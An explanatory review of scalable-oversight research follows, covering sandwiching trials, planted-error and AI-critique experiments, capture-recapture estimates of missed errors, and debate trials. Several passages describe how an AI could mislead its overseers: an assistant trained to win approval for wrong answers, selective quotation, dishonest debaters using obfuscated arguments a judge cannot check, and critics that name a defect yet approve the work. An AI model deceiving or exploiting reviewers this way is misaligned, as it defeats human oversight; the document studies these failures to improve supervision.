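Researchers can summarize a sandwiching trial by the gap recovered, which is the share of the accuracy gap between unaided non-experts and experts that assistance closes:

gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If non-experts are right 60% of the time on their own and 75% with assistance, and experts are right 90% of the time, the fraction of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 0 means assistance made no difference, and a value of 1 means the assisted non-experts matched the experts.

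The fraction does not show whether the assisted people did better than the model alone. Suppose the model in this example is right 80% of the time. A non-expert who copied all its answers without reading them would recover (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.67 of the gap, so the people who recovered 0.5 did worse than the model alone. If the model is right only 65% of the time, copying recovers 0.17, so the people must have improved on the model's answers.

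The fraction is also unstable when the gap is small. If non-experts score 87% and experts 90%, three more correct answers per hundred questions raise the fraction from 0 to 1.

### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues set out to show that sandwiching was feasible with the models of 2022. They simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. To help participants learn which strategies worked, they also showed them the correct answer after each question, which a full trial would not allow. This feedback probably did not inflate the scores much, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the questions.

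Besides the MMLU exam questions, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. These stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes each to read. Participants had five minutes per question, while the model received the whole story.

The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The instructions for QuALITY warned participants that the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked it for the answer, and said the researchers wanted to know whether people could reach 80 or 90%. Participants could question the assistant however they liked and could reset it to erase its memory of the conversation. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice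 would have raised their unaided scores.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. The researchers also tested the model without people, first by asking it each question directly, and then by having it reason through each question 20 times and using a second model to choose the best reasoning. The last row of the table follows from their figures for individuals.

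| | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap recovered by individuals | 0.55 | 0.63 |

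Individuals with the assistant beat the best version of the model by about 10 points on both tasks, so they did more than copy it. They closed 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY.

The expert scores are the weakest part of this calculation. The MMLU figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and if the true value were 85%, the gap recovered would be 0.65 instead of 0.55. The QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit. The two conditions also used different samples of 100 questions. One sample may have been several points easier, but this could hardly explain gains of 18 and 28 points.

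The table includes only four of the five people who worked on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person who scored 84% on MMLU without help and another who scored 89% on QuALITY, because both outperformed the model and so did not count as non-experts under the study's design. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to observe cases where assistance does not help.

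Participants also stated how confident they were in each answer. Calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy over five levels of confidence, fell from 17 to 7 points with the assistant on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than accuracy did, so people who had been slightly underconfident became overconfident. Anyone who used these confidence ratings to decide which MMLU answers needed a second check would have checked too few.

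Many participants asked the assistant for facts before asking for its opinion. One question was about a deed that limited how a buyer could subdivide farmland. The participant asked what a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment were, and then which would cover a limit on lot sizes. After a reset, she pasted in the full question. The assistant correctly chose "negative covenant" both times. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

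These strategies work best when an assistant's mistakes are inconsistent or easy to look up. The assistant that participants used was unreliable, but nobody had trained it to deceive. When participants corrected it, it changed its assumptions, sometimes too readily. A system trained to win approval for wrong answers might repeat the same false definition after every reset, or quote only the sentences that supported its answer. Even with this fairly cooperative assistant, participants sometimes accepted false claims because they sounded confident and plausible.

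The experiment does not show the limits of assistance either. Bowman and colleagues describe chatting with the model as a trivial baseline for more elaborate methods to beat. They also note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had, in effect, already received some training on the task.

### Catching errors or filling in knowledge

The participants may have got much of their gain without evaluating the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the MMLU conversations and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one turn with the model. The paper's suggested explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

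A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time and she accepts its answer whenever she does not know, she scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76%. Both scores are close to the measured ones, even though she never catches a mistake. Her advantage over the model alone would disappear as models came to know everything she knows.

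The length of the conversations is only indirect evidence, since people probably talk longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that the explanation also does not cover QuALITY. They therefore ran a new trial with questions that participants probably could not answer themselves, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each and asked for an answer before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

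Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% but stayed significantly below the model's 75%. If we count the answer key as an expert score of 100%, they recovered 0.36 of the gap between 55% and 100%, while copying the model's answers would have recovered 0.44.

Half of the participants first read arguments by the model for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped on questions that the model had got wrong. In 72 conversations, a participant chose the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by combining the model's replies to different questions. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a competent deceiver or a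 model that was mistaken but self-consistent.

In a second trial, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions whose answers domain experts had verified. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Poor suggestions may explain why the lists didn't help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert.

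Ten people who had only web search also scored 73%, and the best two of them outperformed all 106 participants in the main trial. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that an "unaided" baseline without a search engine can make an assistant look more useful than it is. The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The trial found little benefit from a fairly accurate assistant, although participants had more time and better resources than in 2022.

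### The shrinking supply of suitable tasks

MMLU is no longer suitable for a sandwiching trial with a leading model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites scores above 90% for such models, at least as high as the expert estimate that Bowman and colleagues used. The same happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When researchers created it in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%, but models passed the specialists within about a year. According to Margondai and colleagues, on tasks where models have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly taken one or two years to do so from well below expert level. A team could easily take as long to recruit specialists, write questions and revise its method several times.

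Once the model outperforms the experts, the gap recovered is no longer a valid measure, because non-experts can close the whole gap by copying the model. If non-experts score 60%, experts 90% and the model 95%, copying the model recovers (95 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 1.17 times the gap. The experts also stop being a good source of ground truth, because when they disagree with the model, the model is right more often. Researchers can still use tasks whose correct answers come from another source, such as an experiment or a formal proof, but they are no longer testing whether assistance can replace expert judgment.

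Experts still outperform models on some long, open-ended tasks. *EuroExec* (2026) reports a test with 413 complex questions about decisions that European executives face. Human experts gave adequate answers to more than 90% of them, compared with about 50% for the best of six leading models. The questions could be used in a sandwiching experiment, where the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, but an experimenter would first have to show that non-experts do worse than the model. Grading would also take a lot of expert time. The *EuroExec* evaluation took more than 4,000 hours of expert work, and the paper concludes that automatic scoring could not replace human graders.

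Experts are not always a good standard on such tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared financial models (spreadsheets that forecast a company's results) built by human experts and AI agents. The experts followed the instructions better, and their formulas worked and were easy to check. But some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as those that applied a constant growth rate without a clear reason. A non-expert who learned to match these experts would also learn their shortcuts.

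A task doesn't suit these trials just because people beat models on it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops, on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best model scored 10.6%. People are already reliable on these tasks without help, and the models have no useful information to add.

Whether experts still outperform AI often depends on how long the task takes. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks. If experimenters have to use tasks that take several days, they can include only a few, and a trial with 20 items can detect only very large effects.

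### Stand-ins for a skill gap

Experimenters can also create non-experts. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. For example, the model might read a whole scientific paper while participants see only the abstract, and people who have read the full paper would supply the ground truth. Some debate trials do this with QuALITY, using judges who can't see the story.

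Hiding a text from participants is an easy way to create a gap in expertise, because anyone who reads the text becomes an expert, and the experimenter can adjust the gap by hiding more or less. But the participants lack only information. If the assistant quotes the sentence that settles the question, they understand it immediately, whereas someone who doesn't know string theory could look at the decisive equation and still not see what follows from it. A failure in such a trial is therefore more informative than a success, because people who can't judge reliably when they lack only facts will probably not do better when they also lack the skill to interpret them. The experimenter must also decide whether to let participants confirm that quotations are genuine, which would give them evidence that the assistant can't fake.

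A trial with a time limit tests whether assistance saves time. In the QuALITY trial, most or all of the 45-point gap between unaided participants and experts came from the limit, since the stories require no special knowledge. Saving time matters to reviewers who receive more code than they can read, but a developer could also hire more reviewers. Hiring more wouldn't help if nobody understood the work. Time pressure may also lead people to trust the assistant more.

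Using an older model is the simplest way to restore the experts' advantage. The trial then measures how well people supervise a system whose mistakes are probably easier to notice than those of current models. Other researchers replace the human supervisor with a weaker model. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a large model on imperfect labels from a smaller one, as a form of sandwiching. Researchers can run far more trials this way than with people, but they measure whether the large model learns to do better than its labels, not whether assistance improves anyone's judgment.

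*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps someone who is not a software developer specify a website by asking her small multiple-choice questions. The system then writes a requirements document, and the score is the share of requirements in a hidden target document that this document meets. Language models filled almost every role in the main experiment, which had 37 cases. One played the user, another did the grading, and a language model had also written the target documents, based on real websites.

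With GPT-5 as the writer, the score was 0.48 without interaction, 0.50 after an open conversation and 0.67 after the structured questions. The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after the structured questions (0.55) with its score after an open conversation (0.36). The open conversation did worse than no interaction (0.46), and compared with no interaction the structured questions improved the score by 19%. Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller checks with human users and graders. The simulated user could see the target document, so it may have answered questions that would have confused a real beginner. The main results are therefore evidence that the questions can extract a detailed specification from someone who already has one, and weaker evidence that they help people who do not know what to ask for.

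## Experiments with planted errors and written critiques

An experimenter who plants an error in an output knows it is there, even if no expert would notice it. Planted errors therefore give researchers a ground truth on tasks where specialists no longer outperform the models. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls such changes targeted perturbations and proposes using them to compare kinds of assistance.

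### The steps of the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether critiques help people review code. She starts with 100 functions that pass thorough tests and makes a second version of each that is worse in one known way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of such changes for research papers. The abstract might give a 2.5× speed-up when the results give 2.25×, or one passage might describe the training and test data as the same when another describes separate sets. A careful reader can find these errors without outside knowledge, because the rest of the paper contradicts them.

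The researcher gives each reviewer some functions with critiques and others without. No reviewer sees both versions of a function, since the difference would reveal the flaw. The reviewers and the model that writes the critiques stay the same throughout. For each function, she records the reviewer's verdict, the reason for it and the time taken. A rejection counts as a catch only if the reason names the planted flaw.

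The sound versions matter as much as the flawed ones because they are needed to measure false alarms. Suppose critiques raise the catch rate from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%. Among 1,000 real submissions of which 50 are flawed, reviewers with critiques would catch 10 more flawed functions and reject about 140 more sound ones. An experiment with only flawed functions would show only the improvement in the catch rate.

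The original version may also have flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a test that plants security holes in code from GitHub and assumes the original code had none. If a model reports a real hole that was already there, the scoring counts it as a false alarm.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested written critiques at OpenAI with models now several generations old. The task was to find fault with a summary that answers a question about a text. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the summary described a medieval kingdom. A valid critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

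The researchers trained a model on human-written summaries and critiques. For each question in the main experiment, they used three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters worked on each question, so that each summary was rated once with assistance and once without. The control group wrote all their critiques themselves. The assisted group also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

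Assisted raters found about 50% more flaws. This alone does not show that they judged better, because they may have accepted wrong critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check whether raters had found the intended flaw and whether their other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
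| Raters who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point gain is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the intended flaws. They also made more invalid critiques, about 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2, because they made more critiques of every kind.

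The gain did not come from extra time. In an earlier run, raters took about 6.3 minutes per summary with or without assistance, but found 1.31 flaws with eight critiques and 0.74 without any assistance. Leike considered the main result surprisingly strong for a task that people find fairly easy, and suggested that the raters may not have been very careful. If so, critiques partly made up for inattention, and the result is weaker evidence about tasks that people cannot do even when they try.

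The experiment included no summaries known to be free of flaws, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. Raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques and 78% with them, but nobody knows how many of the additional complaints were justified. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test, in which raters chose the better of two answers and the pooled judgment of five unaided people served as ground truth. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, while those written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

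### What a model can detect and what it writes down

A critique only helps with flaws that the model mentions. A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why, much as a person can recognize a cat in a photo but not explain how it differs from a dog. Saunders and colleagues called the difference between these two abilities the discriminator-critique gap, where a discriminator is a model that estimates whether an answer has a flaw.

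To put both abilities on one scale, the researchers used each of them to choose between answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. As a discriminator, it estimates how likely each answer is to have a flaw, and the researchers take the answer with the lower estimate.
3. As a critic, it writes a critique of each answer. A person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the researchers take the answer with the less severe one.
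4. People compare the chosen answers with an answer picked at random.

If ties count as half a win, a random choice wins 50% of these comparisons and a perfect choice wins 75%. The perfect choice ties half the time, when the better answer is also the one picked at random, and wins outright the rest of the time, so its win rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100%. The gap is the discriminator's win rate minus the critic's. For example, win rates of 62% and 57% would give a gap of 5 points.

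On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. The larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also became better discriminators. The study did not establish why the gap persisted. One possible reason given in the paper is that a discriminator can use clues that would make no sense as a critique. For example, it might detect from the style that a summary came from a rater who often makes mistakes. A larger model would be better at this too.

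The result depends on the task and the scoring. The gap was also positive for logic puzzles, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because a person checks the critiques. The critic can suggest a possible flaw and the person can reject it, whereas the discriminator has only its own estimate. For summaries, people also judged which answer was better, so a flaw that nobody noticed could not count toward the gap.

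Leike found the gap surprisingly small, and his team later struggled to produce a clear one in simple tasks or in code. He took this as a sign that models usually report the flaws they can detect, though it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models got larger. McAleese and colleagues later found a problem with using discriminators as the standard. They trained discriminators to recognize code with planted bugs and looked at the 10% of cases where the largest one was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the bug in about 54% of those cases. A discriminator's score can therefore understate what a model is able to detect, so a small gap does not prove that the critiques include everything the model could have reported.

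Some recent models fail in a different way, by naming a flaw and then approving the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong code changes and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Such critiques could still help someone who reads them instead of only the verdict, so a test of assistance should score the critique and the verdict separately.

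### Critiques of code

The CriticGPT study of 2024 extended the method to programming. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explained each bug as if they had found it in code review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones.

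CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. The comparison was, if anything, unfair to the models, since the bugs had been chosen to be hard for an AI critic. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know the relevant libraries.

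The researchers also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had pointed out. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with these bugs to human ones 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% for model critiques of code with planted bugs. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. But the natural bugs are not a representative sample either, because they include only bugs that someone had already found.

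Before the researchers added a search over alternative critiques, training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A developer who trains and tests a critic on the same kinds of planted bug could therefore make it worse at finding other errors while its test score rises.

All the AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims generally contained more real bugs but also more false ones. To control this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer. They added a bonus to each critique's quality score for every passage it criticized, then chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

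When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than what contractors wrote alone. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those written by unaided people. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they mainly contributed by removing false claims, while CriticGPT found most of the problems. Raters did not clearly value this editing, since they preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone.

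Only one experiment in the study measured whether people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a competitive programming problem, without running any code. The correct solution was the one that passed all the tests. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs this difficult, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the ones they kept.

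### Later studies of reviewers and critics

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which developers reviewed code containing planted issues. Some started with no review, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a review that listed every planted issue. Developers in the last group usually reported all the issues, so they were willing to accept correct criticism. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found no more planted issues than those who worked alone, and they added hardly any to those ChatGPT had already listed. The extra comments in their reviews were mostly about less important matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that reviewers found more low-severity issues but did no better on severe ones and saved no time.

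The result suggests that how much a critique helps depends heavily on what it leaves out. It does not show how often developers would have accepted invented issues, which researchers could test by planting errors in the critiques as well. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a version of this for video captions, in which language models introduce one fault at a time into good human critiques. The altered critique may contain a false claim, omit an error or fail to explain how to fix one. Giving such critiques to human reviewers would show which faults mislead them most.

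Most of the recent work tests models without people. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had language models insert 713 errors into machine learning papers, each of which invalidated one of the paper's main claims. They asked other models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the right passage in its top three for 19.2% of the papers and in its top ten for 39.1%. A reviewer who checked only those ten passages would have missed at least 60% of the errors. Newer models may well do better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports progress on natural errors in equations and proofs, all from papers that had needed a correction or retraction. The best system in the original test found 21.1% of these errors, and a newer model found more than half with a single request. Every paper contained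 an error, so the test did not measure how often models raise false alarms on sound papers.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in experiment designs, which are closer to what someone would have to judge in AI-written research. They used 1,858 pairs of proposals. Each pair had a description of a published experiment and a copy with one methodological flaw. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed only 2% of them. Models had to choose the sounder design, and succeeded on a pair only if they chose correctly in both orders. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

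The models often recognized the problem but dismissed it as standard practice, or considered the flawed design more rigorous because it was more specific. They also did worse when they scored each proposal separately, as reviewers normally do. Opus 5 then rated the original higher than the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A planted-error experiment that shows both versions side by side can therefore make reviewers look considerably better than they are.

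Some of the planted errors that models missed were not errors. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed a sample, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the planted flaws were valid. Among the reviewed pairs on which three leading models had all failed, only 66% were valid. In most of the rest, the reviewers saw a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. This is a particular risk when language models plant the errors, because many of the hardest test items will have incorrect ground truth.

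### How planted errors differ from natural ones

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares planted and natural bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, with twelve AI models as reviewers. The natural bugs are mistakes language models made when writing the designs, and the planted ones change a single operation in a correct design. The reviewers missed natural bugs in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and planted bugs in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A likely reason is that a swapped operator is easy to notice in otherwise correct code, while a model's own mistake is part of code that looks right as a whole. The reviewers also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, which catch rates alone would not show.

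In the CriticGPT study, by contrast, planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones. The difference comes from how the researchers obtained each kind. People trying to deceive an AI critic plant harder bugs than a program that swaps operators does, and bugs that a rater has already caught are easier to find than those nobody has reported. An experimenter can get a wide range of catch rates by choosing what to plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that violated a convention of a specialized field, such as how insurers count days when charging for part of a year.

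One response is to make planted errors more realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted bugs on a scale from obvious sabotage, justified by made-up comments, to mistakes an honest engineer might make. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience sorted bugs into real and synthetic with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also reports no evidence that experienced programmers could tell planted bugs from natural ones. These results rule out the concern that reviewers succeed by noticing something artificial, at least for those bugs and those people. They do not show that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, because the participants in *SWE-Synth* saw each bug together with its fix.

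People also tend to catch a larger share of flaws in experiments than in daily work, because flaws are usually more common in experiments. Expecting a flaw helps models too. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the pairs in *Tampered ML* when the researchers told them that one of the designs contained a flaw.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors do not show how many natural errors remain in an output. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which describes the set of natural errors that Google's team drew on, acknowledges that the papers may contain unrecorded errors. If two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

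Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes the version for errors to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975. Suppose a text has e errors, the first reviewer finds each with probability p, and the second with probability q. The first finds a ≈ pe errors and the second b ≈ qe. If they work independently, they have c ≈ pqe in common. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c then gives

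e ≈ ab / c

If the reviewers find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 errors. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. The estimate is very uncertain with such small numbers. If they had 8 errors in common, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about 10 remaining, and if they had 12 in common, it would be 25, with 2 remaining.

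The larger problem is that reviewers are rarely independent. Suppose the output contains the example's 30 errors and another 30 that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the formula still gives 30, which implies that 5 errors remain when 35 do. The method estimates only the number of errors that these reviewers had some chance of finding. The problem is milder when some errors are just harder than others for both reviewers. They then find the same easy ones, so c is larger than pqe and the estimate is too low.

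*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) provides a test of the formula, because the total number of errors was known. Two AI reviews found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors, with 35 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102. The two reviews had found 85 different errors between them, so someone relying on the estimate would expect about 17 more, but 65 remained.

AI reviewers often share blind spots to some degree. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between the planted errors that different AI reviewers detected in astrophysics papers. The reviewers found visibly different errors, but even these correlations make the estimated number of errors too low. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors, the estimate falls to 83% of the true number at a correlation of 0.2 and to 65% at 0.54. If each catches only a fifth, it falls to 56%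 and 32%. The method is therefore least reliable for difficult work, where people would most like to know what they have missed. When reviewers specialize, the estimate can instead be too high, because a reviewer looking for security holes and one looking for calculation errors will find few of the same errors.

Planted errors offer another way to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and 40 natural ones, there are about 50 natural errors in all, provided both kinds are equally hard to find. If natural errors are harder to find, the estimate is too low, as it was in *RTLReviewBench*. Its reviewers caught 98.2% of the planted bugs and 476 natural ones, which would suggest that they missed about 9 natural bugs, but they actually missed 28.

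Assistance can make capture-recapture misleading even when the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose two people start from the same AI critique, and each confirms the 12 errors it lists and finds no others, much like the developers who added hardly any issues to ChatGPT's review. The formula estimates the total number of errors as 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, so none seem to remain. Using the method on assisted reviews requires at least one reviewer who has not seen the critique.

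## Debate trials with human and model judges

A reviewer who reads a critique still has to decide whether it is right, and nobody corrects the critic when it reports a bug that doesn't exist. Debate adds a second adviser to argue the other side. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who doesn't know the answer decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute.

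### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Testing whether debate helps requires a baseline. The simplest is direct answering, in which the judge has no adviser. The usual one is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who is told to defend the correct answer in half of the sessions and a wrong answer in the other half. The judge can't tell which kind of session it is.

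How well debate appears to work depends on which of these baselines it is compared with. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on their own, 60% after consultancy and 68% after debate. Debate's second adviser raises accuracy by 8 percentage points over consultancy, but the judges still do best with no adviser. A study that reported only debate and consultancy would not show this.

Consultancy is also deliberately pessimistic. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which people rate a single system whose answers may only sound true. If the adviser defends the correct answer in a share q of the sessions, and the judge is right with probability h in those sessions and d in the others, the judge's overall accuracy is

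qh + (1 − q)d

Experimenters set q to one half in consultancy trials. An assistant that gives its own best answer may well have a higher q, in which case a judge who listens to it will do better than judges do in those trials. But nobody knows q for the tasks on which people want to use debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

The early trials were informal. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described debates in which people played both the judges and the debaters. They looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later to suit what the honest debater said. Cross-examination dealt with this by forcing debaters to commit to a meaning. A dishonest debater could also often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano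 called these obfuscated arguments and found no remedy for them.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number N is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. If N were prime, no number from 2 up to √N would divide it. The debater splits this range into a million smaller ranges and claims that each contains no divisor of N. Exactly one of these million claims is false.

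The honest debater can know that N is not prime without knowing which claim is false. If N were prime, then a^(N−1) would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by N, for any whole number a between 1 and N. A computer can quickly find an a for which this fails, but the calculation doesn't reveal a divisor, and there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to find one for a number of this kind. If the judge doesn't understand the theorem behind the calculation, the honest debater can only guess which range contains a divisor, with a one in a million chance of being right. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the divisor is either.

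No simple rule for the judge solves this, because the debate would look the same to the judge whether the long argument was honest or dishonest. If the judge rules against a debater who can't point to the false step, the dishonest debater wins. If the judge ignores long arguments, an honest debater can't use the same argument to defend a number that really is prime.

Such arguments are hard to avoid by writing out every step because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of an AI system's reasoning simple enough for a person to check may be far too long to produce. The debaters therefore have to break the problem into parts and let the judge examine only a few of them. This exposes the error only if the honest debater knows which part contains it.

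### Short stories with and without the text

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled trial on QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The group had found in an earlier study that people did no better when they read one argument for each of two answers. The new trial added counter-arguments by ten professional writers, who earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, and a larger bonus if that side was wrong. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer accused the other side of concealing the masters' bad intentions.

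Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgment, with access to the story and to extracts selected to support each answer. They chose the correct answer 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% when they did not. In both conditions they abstained 7 to 8% of the time and were wrong the rest of the time. When the payment rules strongly encouraged abstaining, they chose correctly 64.7% of the time with the arguments and 66.7% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because the judges had the extracts in both conditions, the trial measured only the effect of adding the arguments and counter-arguments, and judges who doubted these could check the story.

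Michael and colleagues showed judges only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine, not the full story. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

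The judges stated a probability for each answer and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who immediately says 50% scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had immediately said 50%, even though most of their verdicts were correct. This is possible because confident mistakes score very low, such as below −4 for a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer.

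The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over that time. Some of the 10-point difference between the two methods could therefore come from who was judging.

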